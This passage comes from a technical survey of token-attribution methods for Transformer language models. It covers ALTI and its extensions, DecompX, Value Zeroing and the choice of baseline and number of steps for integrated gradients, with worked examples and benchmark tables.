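Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà introduced ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), after finding two problems with using vector length to measure contributions. First, the transformed vectors in a block point in widely different directions, especially in the early layers, so a long vector may add little in the direction of the output. Second, a few coordinates in these models take very large values, and they dominate Euclidean length because it squares every coordinate.

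They therefore measured how close each transformed vector comes to the block's output, biases included. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, known as the L1 or Manhattan distance:

dⱼᵢ = ‖yⱼ − Tⱼ(xᵢ)‖₁.

A smaller distance means a larger contribution. ALTI subtracts the distance from the L1 length of the output, replaces negative results with zero and divides each row by its sum:

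cⱼᵢ = max(0, ‖yⱼ‖₁ − dⱼᵢ) / Σₖ max(0, ‖yⱼ‖₁ − dⱼₖ).

ALTI then multiplies the matrices of these shares across layers, R = C(L) ··· C(2) C(1). It adds no identity matrix because the residual vector is already part of Tⱼ(xⱼ). For a classifier, the heatmap is the row of R for the classification token.

In the example, the distances are 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 and 2 − 1.25 = 0.75. Subtracting them from the output's length of 2 leaves 0.75 and 1.25, and dividing by their sum gives (0.375, 0.625). These happen to equal the shares rollout gave when token 2 was the query in a decoder. If we swap the two values, ALTI's shares become (0.94, 0.06), while rollout's stay the same. Like rollout, ALTI drifts towards early tokens in a decoder, because it multiplies its matrices in the same way.

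For each coordinate, the formula compares the token's value with the output's. If the two have the same sign and the token's value is no larger in size, the formula adds that size to the token's score. If the signs differ, it subtracts that size. If the token's value overshoots the output's, it adds the size of the output's value minus the excess. If nothing cancels and there is no bias, the result is each token's share of the output.

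ALTI can fail when token contributions cancel. In the signed variant, the output of −0.5 has length 0.5, and its distances from the two tokens' contributions are 1.25 and 0.75. Both distances exceed that length, so ALTI truncates both scores to zero and cannot normalize the row. A residual vector usually prevents this. With 10 added at token 2, the output is 9.5 and the shares are about 0.08 and 0.92. With the original values, the shares would be about 0.06 and 0.94, so the heatmap would look almost the same even though token 2's contribution through attention has changed from +1.25 to −1.25.

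Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by deleting tokens and measuring the drop in the predicted class's probability. Comprehensiveness is the average drop after removing the highest-scoring tokens, at several cut-offs up to half the text, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens remain, so lower is better. The table gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency, for BERT on short film-review sentences (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB), business reviews (Yelp) and a task in which the model chooses a singular or plural verb. Integrated gradients, one of the comparison methods, averages gradients along a path from a neutral input.

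| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.076 / 0.102 | 0.108 / 0.292 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.118 / 0.053 | 0.251 / 0.178 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.111 / 0.024 | 0.315 / 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.255 / 0.022 | 0.372 / 0.088 |

ALTI scores best in every case, beating this version of integrated gradients by an average of 58 per cent on comprehensiveness and 38 per cent on sufficiency across all models and datasets. The Yelp figure may be unreliable, because another table in the same paper gives 0.221 for that combination. The comparison also slightly favours ALTI, because Ferrando and colleagues reduced integrated gradients to a length for each token. This discards the sign, so words that opposed the prediction could rank as highly as words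 that supported it. ALTI scores have no signs either, but integrated-gradients scores can keep them.

In the paper's ablations, most of ALTI's improvement over GlobEnc on BERT came from comparing each vector with the output, and little came from the choice of L1 distance. Replacing L1 with Euclidean distance lowered comprehensiveness on SST-2 only from 0.317 to 0.300, while using plain vector lengths lowered it to 0.134. The choice of distance mattered more on RoBERTa, a retrained relative of BERT, where L1 gave 0.266 on full film reviews and Euclidean distance gave 0.203. Including the second normalisation, as GlobEnc does, made almost no difference to ALTI.

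Ferrando and colleagues also compared heatmaps from ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. The top-scoring quarter of tokens overlapped more across models with ALTI than with the gradient methods. They count this as robustness because they think models with the same predictions should have the same explanations. This is weaker evidence than the deletion test, because ten models can agree on a review's sentiment and still rely on different words.

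ALTI's main limitation is that it stops at the last layer's vector and ignores the classifier. It would therefore produce identical heatmaps for the "positive" and "negative" logits from the earlier example, whereas GAE can distinguish them with a separate run for each logit.

### Translation models

A translation model generates each word using the source sentence, which reaches the decoder through cross-attention, and the prefix, which is the part of the translation already written. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) introduced ALTI+, which extends ALTI to cover both.

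In a cross-attention block, the output is a sum of one vector per source position plus the residual vector, which carries what the decoder has gathered so far. ALTI's distance formula scores all of these together. The residual's share then belongs to the positions of the prefix, and the self-attention step just before it determines how to divide that share among them. Call the resulting shares S(l) for source positions and P(l) for prefix positions at decoder layer l. If C is the product of ALTI's matrices over the encoder, the scores of the source tokens build up as

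R(1) = S(1) C,  R(l) = P(l) R(l−1) + S(l) C.

The first term carries forward the source information that lower decoder layers took in, and the second adds what the current layer takes from the encoder. The prefix tokens' scores are the product of the P matrices alone.

One test compared the cross-attention scores with links that human annotators had drawn between German words and their English translations. The alignment error rate, where lower is better, was 47.7 per cent for attention weights, 41.4 for the lengths of the weighted vectors and 38.8 for ALTI's shares. Adding the residual connection and normalisation to the lengths raised their error rate slightly, to 42.5. The test measures plausibility, and Ferrando and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation need not look like a human alignment.

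They also measured how much of each encoder vector still comes from the token at its own position, and found 41 per cent after six layers of a German–English model and over 47 per cent after twelve layers of a multilingual one. Brunner and colleagues' gradient measure gave only 10.7 per cent after BERT's twelve layers. The models differ, so the figures don't compare directly, but ALTI's higher estimate fits better with how easily Brunner and colleagues recovered the original tokens.

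ALTI+ also helped explain why decoders in translation models often give most of their cross-attention to the final full stop or the end-of-sentence marker. These source tokens contribute little, and the residual connection carries information from the prefix instead. The separator token in BERT seems to serve a similar purpose.

### ALTI-Logit

The target itself can also be decomposed using a sum of vectors, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) does for language models that normalise before each attention and feed-forward step. In such a model, the residual connection makes the final vector the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward steps. The logit for a word w is the dot product of this vector with w's column U_w in the output matrix, so it equals the sum of each part's dot product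 with U_w.

Each attention output is in turn a sum over positions. Position j in layer l therefore changes the logit by

uⱼ(l) = T(xⱼ) · U_w,

which can be positive or negative. For a difference between two logits, such as "has" minus "have", the method subtracts the two updates.

A position is not the same thing as an input token once mixing has begun. ALTI-Logit therefore divides each update among the input tokens, using ALTI's shares R(l−1) for all the layers below:

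score of token i = Σₗ Σⱼ uⱼ(l) Rⱼᵢ(l−1).

Suppose the two-token example is the top layer of a model and its output is the logit. The updates are 0.75 from position 1 and 1.25 from position 2. Suppose that, according to ALTI, the vector at position 2 is 40 per cent token 1 and 60 per cent token 2, while position 1 still contains only token 1. Token 1 then scores 0.75 + 0.4 × 1.25 = 1.25 and token 2 scores 0.75, so the ranking reverses. In the signed variant, the scores are 0.25 and −0.75. A simpler version, called Logit, skips the last step and credits each position's update to the token at that position.

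ALTI-Logit regains both the target and the sign. But it assumes that a token making up 40 per cent of a vector, as token 1 might, accounts for 40 per cent of that vector's effect on the logit. Token 1's part might point in a direction that leaves this logit unchanged or lowers it.

The method also leaves out part of the prediction, because it doesn't trace feed-forward updates back to any token. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, explain that the token scores and feed-forward updates together add up to the logit, apart from biases. If a feed-forward step added 3 to the example's logit of 2, the heatmap would still add up to 2 and wouldn't show which words caused the other 3.

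In GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, Ferrando and colleagues found single feed-forward neurons that help with grammar. One promotes singular nouns over plural ones after "this" or "that", such as "movie" over "movies" in "William described this". Another promotes plural nouns after "these" or "those". The determiner causes these feed-forward updates, but ALTI-Logit does not attribute them to it.

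The heatmap evaluation used sentences in which grammar identifies the word that decides between two continuations. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the deciding word always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. Some of the results for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) are below. "Gradient length" ranks tokens by the size of their gradient.

| Task and deciding word | Leave-one-out | Gradient length | Gradient×Input | Logit | ALTI-Logit | Random |
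|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Karla … herself": the name | 0.974 | 0.778 | 0.713 | 0.790 | 0.974 | 0.681 |
| "that smooth horse": the determiner | 0.631 | 0.205 | 0.352 | 0.932 | 0.615 | 0.413 |
| "hated by the teachers": the verb | 0.506 | 0.721 | 0.440 | 0.368 | 0.514 | 0.369 |
| Verb number, subject about 16 tokens back | 0.411 | 0.489 | 0.256 | 0.418 | 0.625 | 0.226 |
| Recipient's name, mentioned earlier | 0.643 | 0.829 | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.239 |

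In the last task, a sentence such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to" should end with "Evelyn", and the deciding word is her name in the first clause. ALTI-Logit had its clearest advantage when the deciding word was far from the predicted word. Tracing the mixing made the results worse when the determiner was close to the noun, and gradient length did better on the passive verbs. On one task where the deciding word is "even", ALTI-Logit scored 0.417 with the smaller GPT-2, below the random baseline of 0.599.

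Leave-one-out often ranked other words above the deciding word, even though deleting the deciding word should have the largest effect if it were all that mattered to the model. Deleting words may have left broken sentences that disrupted the model's predictions, or the model may have relied on more than the grammar requires. The rank score can't distinguish these explanations, so it is only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

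The model's individual heads provide better evidence. Earlier researchers intervened on GPT-2 Small's heads in the recipient task and found that some late heads promote the correct name and others suppress it. Without any interventions, Ferrando and colleagues split the logit updates by head and found the same pattern, with the right signs.

They also applied the logit updates to translation, where the alignment error rate fell to 26.0 per cent, compared with 38.8 for ALTI's distances. On the multilingual model it was 27.3 per cent, compared with 96.4 for attention weights. The error rate improved partly because the method can explain the logit of the reference translation's word even when the model predicted a different one.

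ALTI-Logit requires a second, specially written pass through the model after the ordinary one. The original code covered GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM. Arras and colleagues adapted it to Meta's Llama models, but left out BERT because BERT normalises after each step, which would require a substantial redesign. They also compared ALTI-Logit with LRP.

### DecompX

In DecompX, Modarressi and colleagues keep a separate vector for each input token at every position instead of reducing these vectors to shares. The vectors at a position always add up to the network's own vector there, and each layer transforms all of them. With the attention weights and σ fixed, the attention block and normalisation apply to each vector separately, as in the sum at the start of this section. Because DecompX doesn't calculate what fraction of a vector comes from each token, it also avoids ALTI-Logit's assumption about proportional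 effects.

Biases and nonlinear functions still need a rule, because a bias doesn't come from any one token and a nonlinear function of a sum doesn't split into a part for each token. DecompX divides each bias among the tokens in proportion to the absolute dot product between the bias and the token's vector. With a bias of 0.4 in the two-token example, token 1 receives 0.15 and token 2 receives 0.25, so their contributions become 0.9 and 1.5, which add up to the correct total of 2.4.

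For the activation function in a feed-forward network, DecompX draws a straight line from the origin through the point the network reached. If a neuron's input is x and its output is f(x), the slope is

θ = f(x) / x,

and the method multiplies every token's part of x by this same θ. The parts then add up to f(x) exactly. The rule assumes that f(0) = 0 and that f never decreases. GELU, the activation function in BERT, breaks the second condition slightly below zero, and Modarressi and colleagues ignore the small error.

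In the capped example from the previous section, an input of 2 and an output of 1 give a slope of 0.5, so the contributions become (0.375, 0.625). Hao and colleagues' integral gives the same result but requires averaging over steps.

The same rule can hide a contribution completely. Suppose the signed variant feeds a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The sum of −0.5 becomes 0, so θ is 0 and both tokens score zero. But with token 1's term alone, the output would be 0.75. Token 2 switched the neuron off, and DecompX gives it no negative score. Modarressi and colleagues acknowledge that a different slope for each part might capture more, and say they chose a single slope for simplicity and so that the parts would add up.

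Because DecompX keeps the vectors through to the top of the model, it can also pass them through the classifier. This produces one signed score per token and class, and the scores for a class add up to its logit. Plain ALTI and GlobEnc don't produce scores like these. In one test sentence pair, where the model predicted that one sentence followed from the other, ALTI and GlobEnc both highlighted the words "or bolted". DecompX showed that these words had mattered for the contradiction label instead.

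On four English classification tasks, Modarressi and colleagues masked tokens from the highest score to the lowest and averaged BERT's accuracy over all masking rates. On short film-review sentences, the average accuracy was 40.8 per cent with DecompX's ranking, 57.7 with ALTI's, 64.5 with integrated gradients and 67.1 with GlobEnc's (lower is better). When they kept only the top tenth of tokens in DecompX's ranking, accuracy fell by 2.6 points from the original 92.9 per cent, compared with 7.3 points for the next-best decomposition method and 15.6 for the best gradient method.

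These gaps overstate how much better the decomposition itself is. DecompX ranks tokens by a signed score for the predicted class, so it masks the words supporting that class first. Modarressi and colleagues scored tokens under the gradient methods by vector length, which doesn't distinguish supporting words from opposing ones, and they approximated integrated gradients with only about ten steps. Their ablations suggest that targeting the predicted class matters most, since removing the classifier from DecompX hurt more than removing the feed-forward networks or the biases did.

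The ablations support keeping the vectors separate. Even without the classifier, feed-forward networks and biases, DecompX outperformed GlobEnc, which multiplies vector lengths across layers. Adding feed-forward networks to GlobEnc helped only modestly, reducing accuracy under masking from 67.1 to 64.9 per cent. Biases hardly affected the ranking, but leaving them out shifted the zero point, so the colours no longer separated supporting words from opposing ones.

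Decomposition takes a lot of memory because an encoder processing 1,000 tokens needs a million vectors in each layer, one for every pair of tokens. Modarressi and colleagues lacked the resources to evaluate DecompX on larger language models.

### Value Zeroing

The methods so far divide up an output the network has already computed. Value Zeroing, the main proposal of *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, changes the computation and observes the result. To measure how much position j takes from token i in a layer, it sets token i's value vector to zero in every head while computing position j, leaves the attention weights alone and runs the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward network. The score is the cosine distance between the new output vector and the original one, which depends on the angle between them and not on their lengths:

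cⱼᵢ = 1 − cos(yⱼ without token i's value, yⱼ),

where y is now the output of the whole layer.

Value Zeroing zeroes only a token's value because removing the token would also change the queries and keys, and with them the attention weights. Keeping those weights fixed makes the method a cleaner measure of mixing, but like the decompositions, it does not capture a token's effect on them.

In the two-token example, zeroing token 1's value leaves an output of 1.25, and zeroing token 2's leaves 0.75. The absolute changes are 0.75 and 1.25, the same as the lengths of the tokens' contributions. The cosine distance is 0 in both cases because all positive numbers have the same direction. In the signed variant, zeroing token 2 changes the output from −0.5 to 0.75, which reverses its direction and gives the maximum distance of 2, while zeroing token 1 still gives 0. The problem is less extreme for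 real vectors, which have many coordinates, but a token that only lengthens or shortens the output still scores zero. The scores are also unsigned and not specific to a target output. To obtain a heatmap over input tokens, the method multiplies the layers' score matrices together by rollout.

In the grammar test with hidden words, Value Zeroing gave the cue word more credit than the other mixing methods did in every layer of BERT. Vector lengths that included the residual connection and normalisation made BERT appear unable to use the cue at all. Including the feed-forward network reversed that impression, which suggests that a method that stops at the attention block, as ALTI does, can misrepresent a single layer.

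In a second test, the researchers checked whether the layers that appear to use the cue also contain the information it provides. They trained small classifiers to predict "singular" or "plural" from the hidden word's vector in each layer, and compared how well they did with the score each method assigned to the cue there. The rank correlation was 0.65 for Value Zeroing, 0.52 for the lengths of weighted value vectors and −0.01 for ALTI's shares before multiplication across layers. Each correlation is based on only about a dozen layers, so the difference between 0.65 and 0.52 means little, but ALTI's result is a good reason not to treat its shares in individual layers as descriptions of what the model is doing.

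Value Zeroing's advantage was smaller when the layers were combined. The researchers blanked out each word in turn and correlated the change in the model's prediction with the scores. The correlation for Value Zeroing was 0.26 on the original BERT and 0.31 after fine-tuning on the task. ALTI's were 0.17 and 0.19, and GlobEnc's were slightly below zero. All of these correlations are weak. Modarressi and colleagues criticise the test for its simple measure and its use of rollout, which reduces each method, including Value Zeroing, to one number per pair of tokens in each layer.

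## Integrated gradients on token embeddings and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients treats the whole network as one function from token embeddings to the target. It moves the embeddings in a straight line from a reference input, called the baseline, to their actual values, and averages the gradient along this path. The attention weights and normalisation factors, which most of the decompositions in the previous section hold fixed, change as the embeddings move, so a token's score also includes its effect on where the model attends. But every score is relative to the baseline, and there is no obvious baseline for text.

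### The formula and its properties

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined the method for any differentiable network. For a target F, embeddings x and a baseline x′,

score of token i = Σₖ (xᵢₖ − x′ᵢₖ) · ∫₀¹ gᵢₖ(α) dα,

where gᵢₖ(α) is the gradient ∂F/∂xᵢₖ at the point x′ + α(x − x′). The path starts at the baseline, where α = 0, and ends at the real input, where α = 1.

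The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. At each point of the path, the gradient times the direction of travel, summed over all coordinates, is the rate at which F changes, and integrating that rate gives the total change. Completeness rules out the zero scores that plain gradients give in the capped version of the two-token example. With an all-zero baseline, integrated gradients gives the tokens scores of 0.13 and 0.87.

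Integrated gradients is also implementation invariant. Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, because gradients depend only on the function. You et al. give the example of the product x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4). With a zero baseline, each factor gets a score of 8, a third of the output, whether the network first multiplies x₁ and x₂ or x₂ and x₃. Relevance propagation can give different scores for the two orders.

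Other paths from the baseline to the input share both properties. Sundararajan and colleagues preferred the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same role in the function and have the same values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such uniqueness results hold only within a class of methods chosen in advance. Shapley values satisfy the same axioms but fall outside the class of single paths, because they average over every order in which the inputs could switch from baseline to actual value. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline and the input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, while the Shapley average gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

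### How many steps to take

A program replaces the integral with an average over m points:

∫₀¹ gᵢₖ(α) dα ≈ (1/m) Σₛ gᵢₖ(s/m), for s = 1, …, m.

Each point requires a forward and a backward pass. Completeness provides a check on the result. The scores should sum to the difference between the model's outputs on the input and on the baseline, and if the two disagree by more than about 5 per cent, m needs to be larger. Cui and Fan point out that one step from a zero baseline is the same as the plain gradient method. In the two-token example, that gives −0.07 and 1.25, which together fall 41 per cent short of the output. Ten steps bring the shortfall under 5 per cent.

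Real models need more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 were usually enough, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine settings on language models and chose 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral and 1,000 for Qwen, where the sum of the attributions converged more slowly.

Passing the check is weak evidence that the heatmap is good. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, raised the number of steps on BERT from 50 to 250. The gap between the sum and its correct value fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but comprehensiveness rose only from 0.345 to 0.352. The check measures numerical accuracy, so attributions computed with a badly chosen baseline can still pass it.

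### The two-token example from two baselines

In the example, the inputs are the attention logits z = (ln 3, 0) and the values v = (1, 5), and the output is 2. One possible baseline sets all four inputs to zero. Another sets both logits to zero and both values to their average, 3.

| | Token 1, value | Token 1, logit | Token 1, total | Token 2, total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From all zeros | 0.631 | −0.476 | 0.155 | 1.845 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
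| From z = 0, v = (3, 3) | −1.262 | −0.476 | −1.738 | 0.738 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

Along either path, token 1's attention weight rises from 0.5 to 0.75, with an average of 0.631. With the all-zeros baseline, token 1's value rises by 1 and receives an attribution of 0.631. With the second baseline, its value falls by 2 and receives −1.262. Token 1's logit has a negative attribution in both cases, because raising it moves attention towards the smaller value. Token 2's logit starts and ends at zero, so token 2's attribution comes only from its value.

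Token 1's attribution changes sign with the baseline, and each sign is correct for its baseline. Compared with no input, token 1 raises the output slightly. Compared with two average tokens that share the attention equally, it lowers the output, because its value is low and it takes most of the attention. The second result agrees in sign with leave-one-out, where deleting token 1 raises the output by 3 and deleting token 2 lowers it by 1.

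Zero isn't a neutral attention logit either. The softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so (0, −ln 3) gives the same attention weights as (ln 3, 0). But with an all-zero baseline, only token 2's logit now changes along the path, so token 2 receives the −0.476 and the scores become 0.631 and 1.369.

### Why text has no neutral input

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline, which is a valid input and shows no object. A language model's vocabulary has no equivalent, because every token has a meaning or a function, and a vector of zeros is not the embedding of any token.

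A second difficulty is that the vector halfway between the embedding of "good" and a baseline usually doesn't correspond to any word, and the model never processed such a vector in training. The path also moves every word's embedding at once. When all the embeddings are 40 per cent of the way from the baseline to their actual values, the model may be in a state that has little to do with its state at either end of the path, but the gradients from that point count as much as the others.

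Because the formula multiplies by xᵢₖ − x′ᵢₖ, a token that equals the baseline always scores zero. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes this problem for images, where a black baseline assigns no attribution to the black parts of an object. In text, a mask-token baseline gives a score of zero to any mask token already in the input, however much the prediction depends on it.

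### The baselines in use

| Baseline | What the scores then explain | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | What the embeddings add to an input without any | The model has never seen such an input |
| Padding token | What the words add to a row of filler | Training barely shapes this vector |
| Mask token | What the words add to blanks in the same places | Many language models have no mask token |
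| Mean embedding | What sets these words apart from an average word | The average is not a word |
| Many sampled inputs, averaged | Why the output differs from the usual output | The cost grows with each sample |
| Contrasting sentence | Why the output differs from that sentence's output | Both sentences need matching positions |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the zero vector as the baseline for text. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so the zero vector represents a completely unimportant word. With this baseline, they found that a question classifier sensibly relied on "how many" to predict a numeric answer, but also relied on "charles" to predict a yes/no answer, which is a flaw. That classifier was not a Transformer. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no pattern in the integrated gradients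 scores for a question-answering model, and suggested that the zero baseline might be to blame.

*AD-KD* (2023) justifies padding tokens as a baseline on the grounds that they usually have no influence on the prediction. But that is normally because the model masks them out of its attention, and it does attend to them when they are used as a baseline. Enguehard objects that an untrained padding embedding could happen to lie close to a particular word's embedding, and prefers the mask token, which BERT-type models learn to treat as a missing word.

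Enguehard's measurements support using the mask token as the baseline. Switching integrated gradients from padding to mask raised comprehensiveness on BERT from 0.235 to 0.345 on short film-review sentences and from 0.117 to 0.302 on full reviews. Scores also improved on RoBERTa and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The gains in comprehensiveness don't seem to come from the test, which could favour a mask baseline if it also blanks words with the mask token. Gradient×Input has no baseline, and its comprehensiveness on the short sentences hardly differed between the two sets of runs. Its score on log-odds, another of Enguehard's measures, did differ, so the gains on that measure are less reliable.

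Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, found the opposite. They explained a RoBERTa model that scores how goal-directed a text is, and compared four baselines on tweets, film reviews and personal stories. The mask token gave the worst comprehensiveness and sufficiency throughout, by small but statistically significant margins, while zero, padding and the mean embedding were about equal. Enguehard's RoBERTa models gained from the mask token, so the type of model can't explain the disagreement. The two studies differ in both the task and the details of the deletion test, and either may be the cause. No baseline is best in every case, so it makes sense to compare at least two on the model being explained.

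Aghababaei and colleagues chose the zero baseline partly because it gave the model output closest to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues also recommend a baseline x′ with F(x′) near zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output itself. Their advice was meant for probabilities, whereas a logit of zero has no special meaning because the final softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If the output being explained is the difference between two logits, zero is a reasonable starting point because the model then gives both options equal probability. The baseline should also contain nothing that could itself show up in the heatmap.

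A mask baseline makes most sense in a model trained on masks at every position. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses one for a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked text. It argues that a model trained only to predict the next token has no learned state for "absent". It also claims that every point on the path from baseline to input is a state from training, but only the two ends are. The points between them are mixtures of mask and token embeddings that no training example contained.

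For models without a mask token, *AxBench* (2025) uses the embedding of a single space as the baseline, with 50 integration steps. A space is at least a real token, although a sequence of only spaces is unusual text. *AxBench* also sums absolute values, which discards the signs.

Expected gradients avoids dependence on one arbitrary baseline by running integrated gradients from each of several sampled inputs and averaging the scores. As *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows, the averaged scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. In the two-token example, averaging the scores from the two baselines gives −0.79 and 1.29, which add up to 0.5. This equals the output, 2, minus the average of the baseline outputs, 0 and 3. The method takes a lot of computation. *XU-RS* (2026) used 128 training texts as baselines, with 512 steps for all but five, which used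 2,048. The final calculation alone took 73,216 gradient evaluations.

The most specific baseline is a contrasting sentence, which isolates the effect of the words that differ. For example, to find out why a model continues "The pictures of Martha" with "do", we could use "The picture of Martha" as the baseline. Every word the sentences share scores zero, so by completeness "pictures" gets the whole difference in output. When only one token differs, integration is unnecessary, because running the model on both sentences and subtracting the outputs gives the same number. Integration becomes useful when several tokens differ and the credit has to be divided among them.

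Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their 2025 benchmark because the baseline and the number of steps need tuning, and in ordinary use there are no known correct attributions to tune them against. The objection is fair, but users can choose a baseline to suit the question they want to answer instead of its score on a test. A heatmap should be labelled with its baseline, and if a word's attribution changes sign under a second reasonable baseline, the heatmap should show both results.

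### Position embeddings and special tokens

BERT and GPT-2 add a learned position embedding to each token's embedding. The path should normally change only the token embedding and hold the position embedding fixed, so that the scores measure what each word contributes at its position. If the path scales the sum of the two vectors, each score mixes the effect of the word with the effect of its position. Llama models have no position embedding to hold fixed because they encode position by rotating the queries and keys inside attention, so token order stays intact along the whole path.

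Special tokens should also keep their actual embeddings in the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues did this with the start and end markers of a translation system, and Aghababaei and colleagues with the classification, separator and padding tokens. A token held fixed scores zero, and its influence becomes part of F(x′). If these tokens vary, part of the total goes to markers that carry no content, and the words' scores no longer add up to the difference being explained. The attention mask must stay the same at every step so that the model never attends to real padding.

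If a prompt has fixed instructions followed by a user's text, and the baseline keeps those instructions unchanged, integrated gradients divides the change in output among the user's words only.

### Zero baselines in models that normalise first

Most current language models normalise before each step. Llama models use RMSNorm, from *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which divides a vector by the root mean square r of its coordinates. Leaving out its learned scaling,

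RMSNorm(x) = x / √(r² + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying x by a positive number α multiplies r by α as well, so if ε is negligible the two cancel:

RMSNorm(αx) = RMSNorm(x) for every α > 0.

On the path from a zero baseline, each embedding is αx. Layer normalization removes the factor α, so the first attention layer receives the same input and computes the same output at α = 0.02 as at α = 1. Its input is zero only at α = 0, so the embeddings' entire effect through this layer's attention occurs in a jump next to the baseline. Activations in the rest of the model still change gradually, because the residual connection adds αx to the attention layer's constant output.

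The jump is wider when ε is larger or the embeddings are shorter. The normalised vector reaches 71 per cent of its full length where αr = √ε, which is at about α = 0.003 for r = 1 and ε = 0.00001. A 50-step sum takes its first gradient at α = 0.02, so it captures only about 3 per cent of the change in the normalised vector. If the sum also includes α = 0, the result is more than six times the true change. For r = 0.02, the jump extends to about α = 0.16, and 50 steps sample it well. Anyone using a zero baseline should therefore compare the model's ε with the size of its embeddings.

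If the integration steps miss the jump, the completeness check can reveal the error as a gap in the sum of the attributions. Placing more steps near zero closes the gap, but the attributions are still hard to justify. Embeddings with larger norms reach full strength at smaller values of α, so the order in which tokens take effect depends on their norms, even though these norms do not affect the first attention layer at the real input.

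Layer normalisation behaves in the same way. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, proved that the gradient of a layer normalisation times its input tends to zero as ε does. Since this holds at every positive α, integrated gradients computed with any fixed number of steps also tends to zero if the steps leave out the starting point. They also tested integrated gradients with 50 steps on the image model ViT-Base, measuring how quickly predictions failed as the highest-scoring parts of each picture were covered. Averaged over four datasets, integrated gradients scored 36.6, no better than Gradient×Input at 37.0, despite using fifty times the computation. Higher scores are better, and a random order gets 26.9. The test does not isolate the effect of the jump, because a ViT adds position embeddings before its first normalisation, so a blank picture doesn't produce zero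 vectors there.

The evidence from language models is also indirect. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) ran integrated gradients on a language model with a zero baseline and found that it gave far too much weight to early tokens, hiding the deciding word, "Columbia". The paper traces this to large gradients at low α, where the inputs are least like real text, and concludes that the method works poorly for large language models. Normalisation would produce such gradients. According to *Observable Propagation* (2023), the gradient through a layer normalisation is inversely proportional to the size of its input, so it is about 50 times larger at α = 0.02 than at α = 1.

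In the signed sum of the original formula, these large terms cancel at the first normalisation, because stretching a vector doesn't change its normalised form. *Jacobian Scopes* instead scores each token by the length of its vector of terms, which prevents this cancellation. Its negative conclusion may partly result from that choice, and it is based on an illustrated case.

A baseline made of real token embeddings avoids the jump because the path gradually changes each vector's direction, not only its length. GPT-2 adds position embeddings before its first normalisation, and holding them fixed along the path has a similar effect because that normalisation never receives a vector of zeros.

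### Discretized integrated gradients

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, kept the padding baseline but changed the path so that it passes near real words. Their method starts at the input word and picks an anchor from its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. It then adjusts the anchor so that every coordinate lies between those of the word and the baseline, which allows an ordinary step-by-step sum. The adjusted point is added to the path, and the search continues from the original anchor.

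For example, suppose the word is at (4, 2), the baseline is at (0, 0), the path has four steps, and the anchor is at (3, 5). The 3 is between 0 and 4, so it stays. The 5 is outside the range from 0 to 2, so the method replaces it with 1.5, which is the word's coordinate moved a quarter of the way to the baseline. The path therefore goes through (3, 1.5). One version of the method picks the anchor that needs the smallest adjustment, and another picks the one with the most coordinates already in range.

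On DistilBERT and short film-review sentences, the first version reduced the points' average distance to the nearest real word from 0.344 to 0.229, though the points were still not real words. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.248 to 0.310 in the same test and from 0.107 to 0.221 for BERT on full reviews. It fell only for RoBERTa on full reviews, from 0.226 to 0.198.

Enguehard repeated the comparison with both baselines. The table shows comprehensiveness on the short sentences.

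| Method | Baseline | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Padding | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Discretized | Padding | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
| Sequential | Padding | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| Integrated gradients | Mask | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| Discretized | Mask | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
| Sequential | Mask | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

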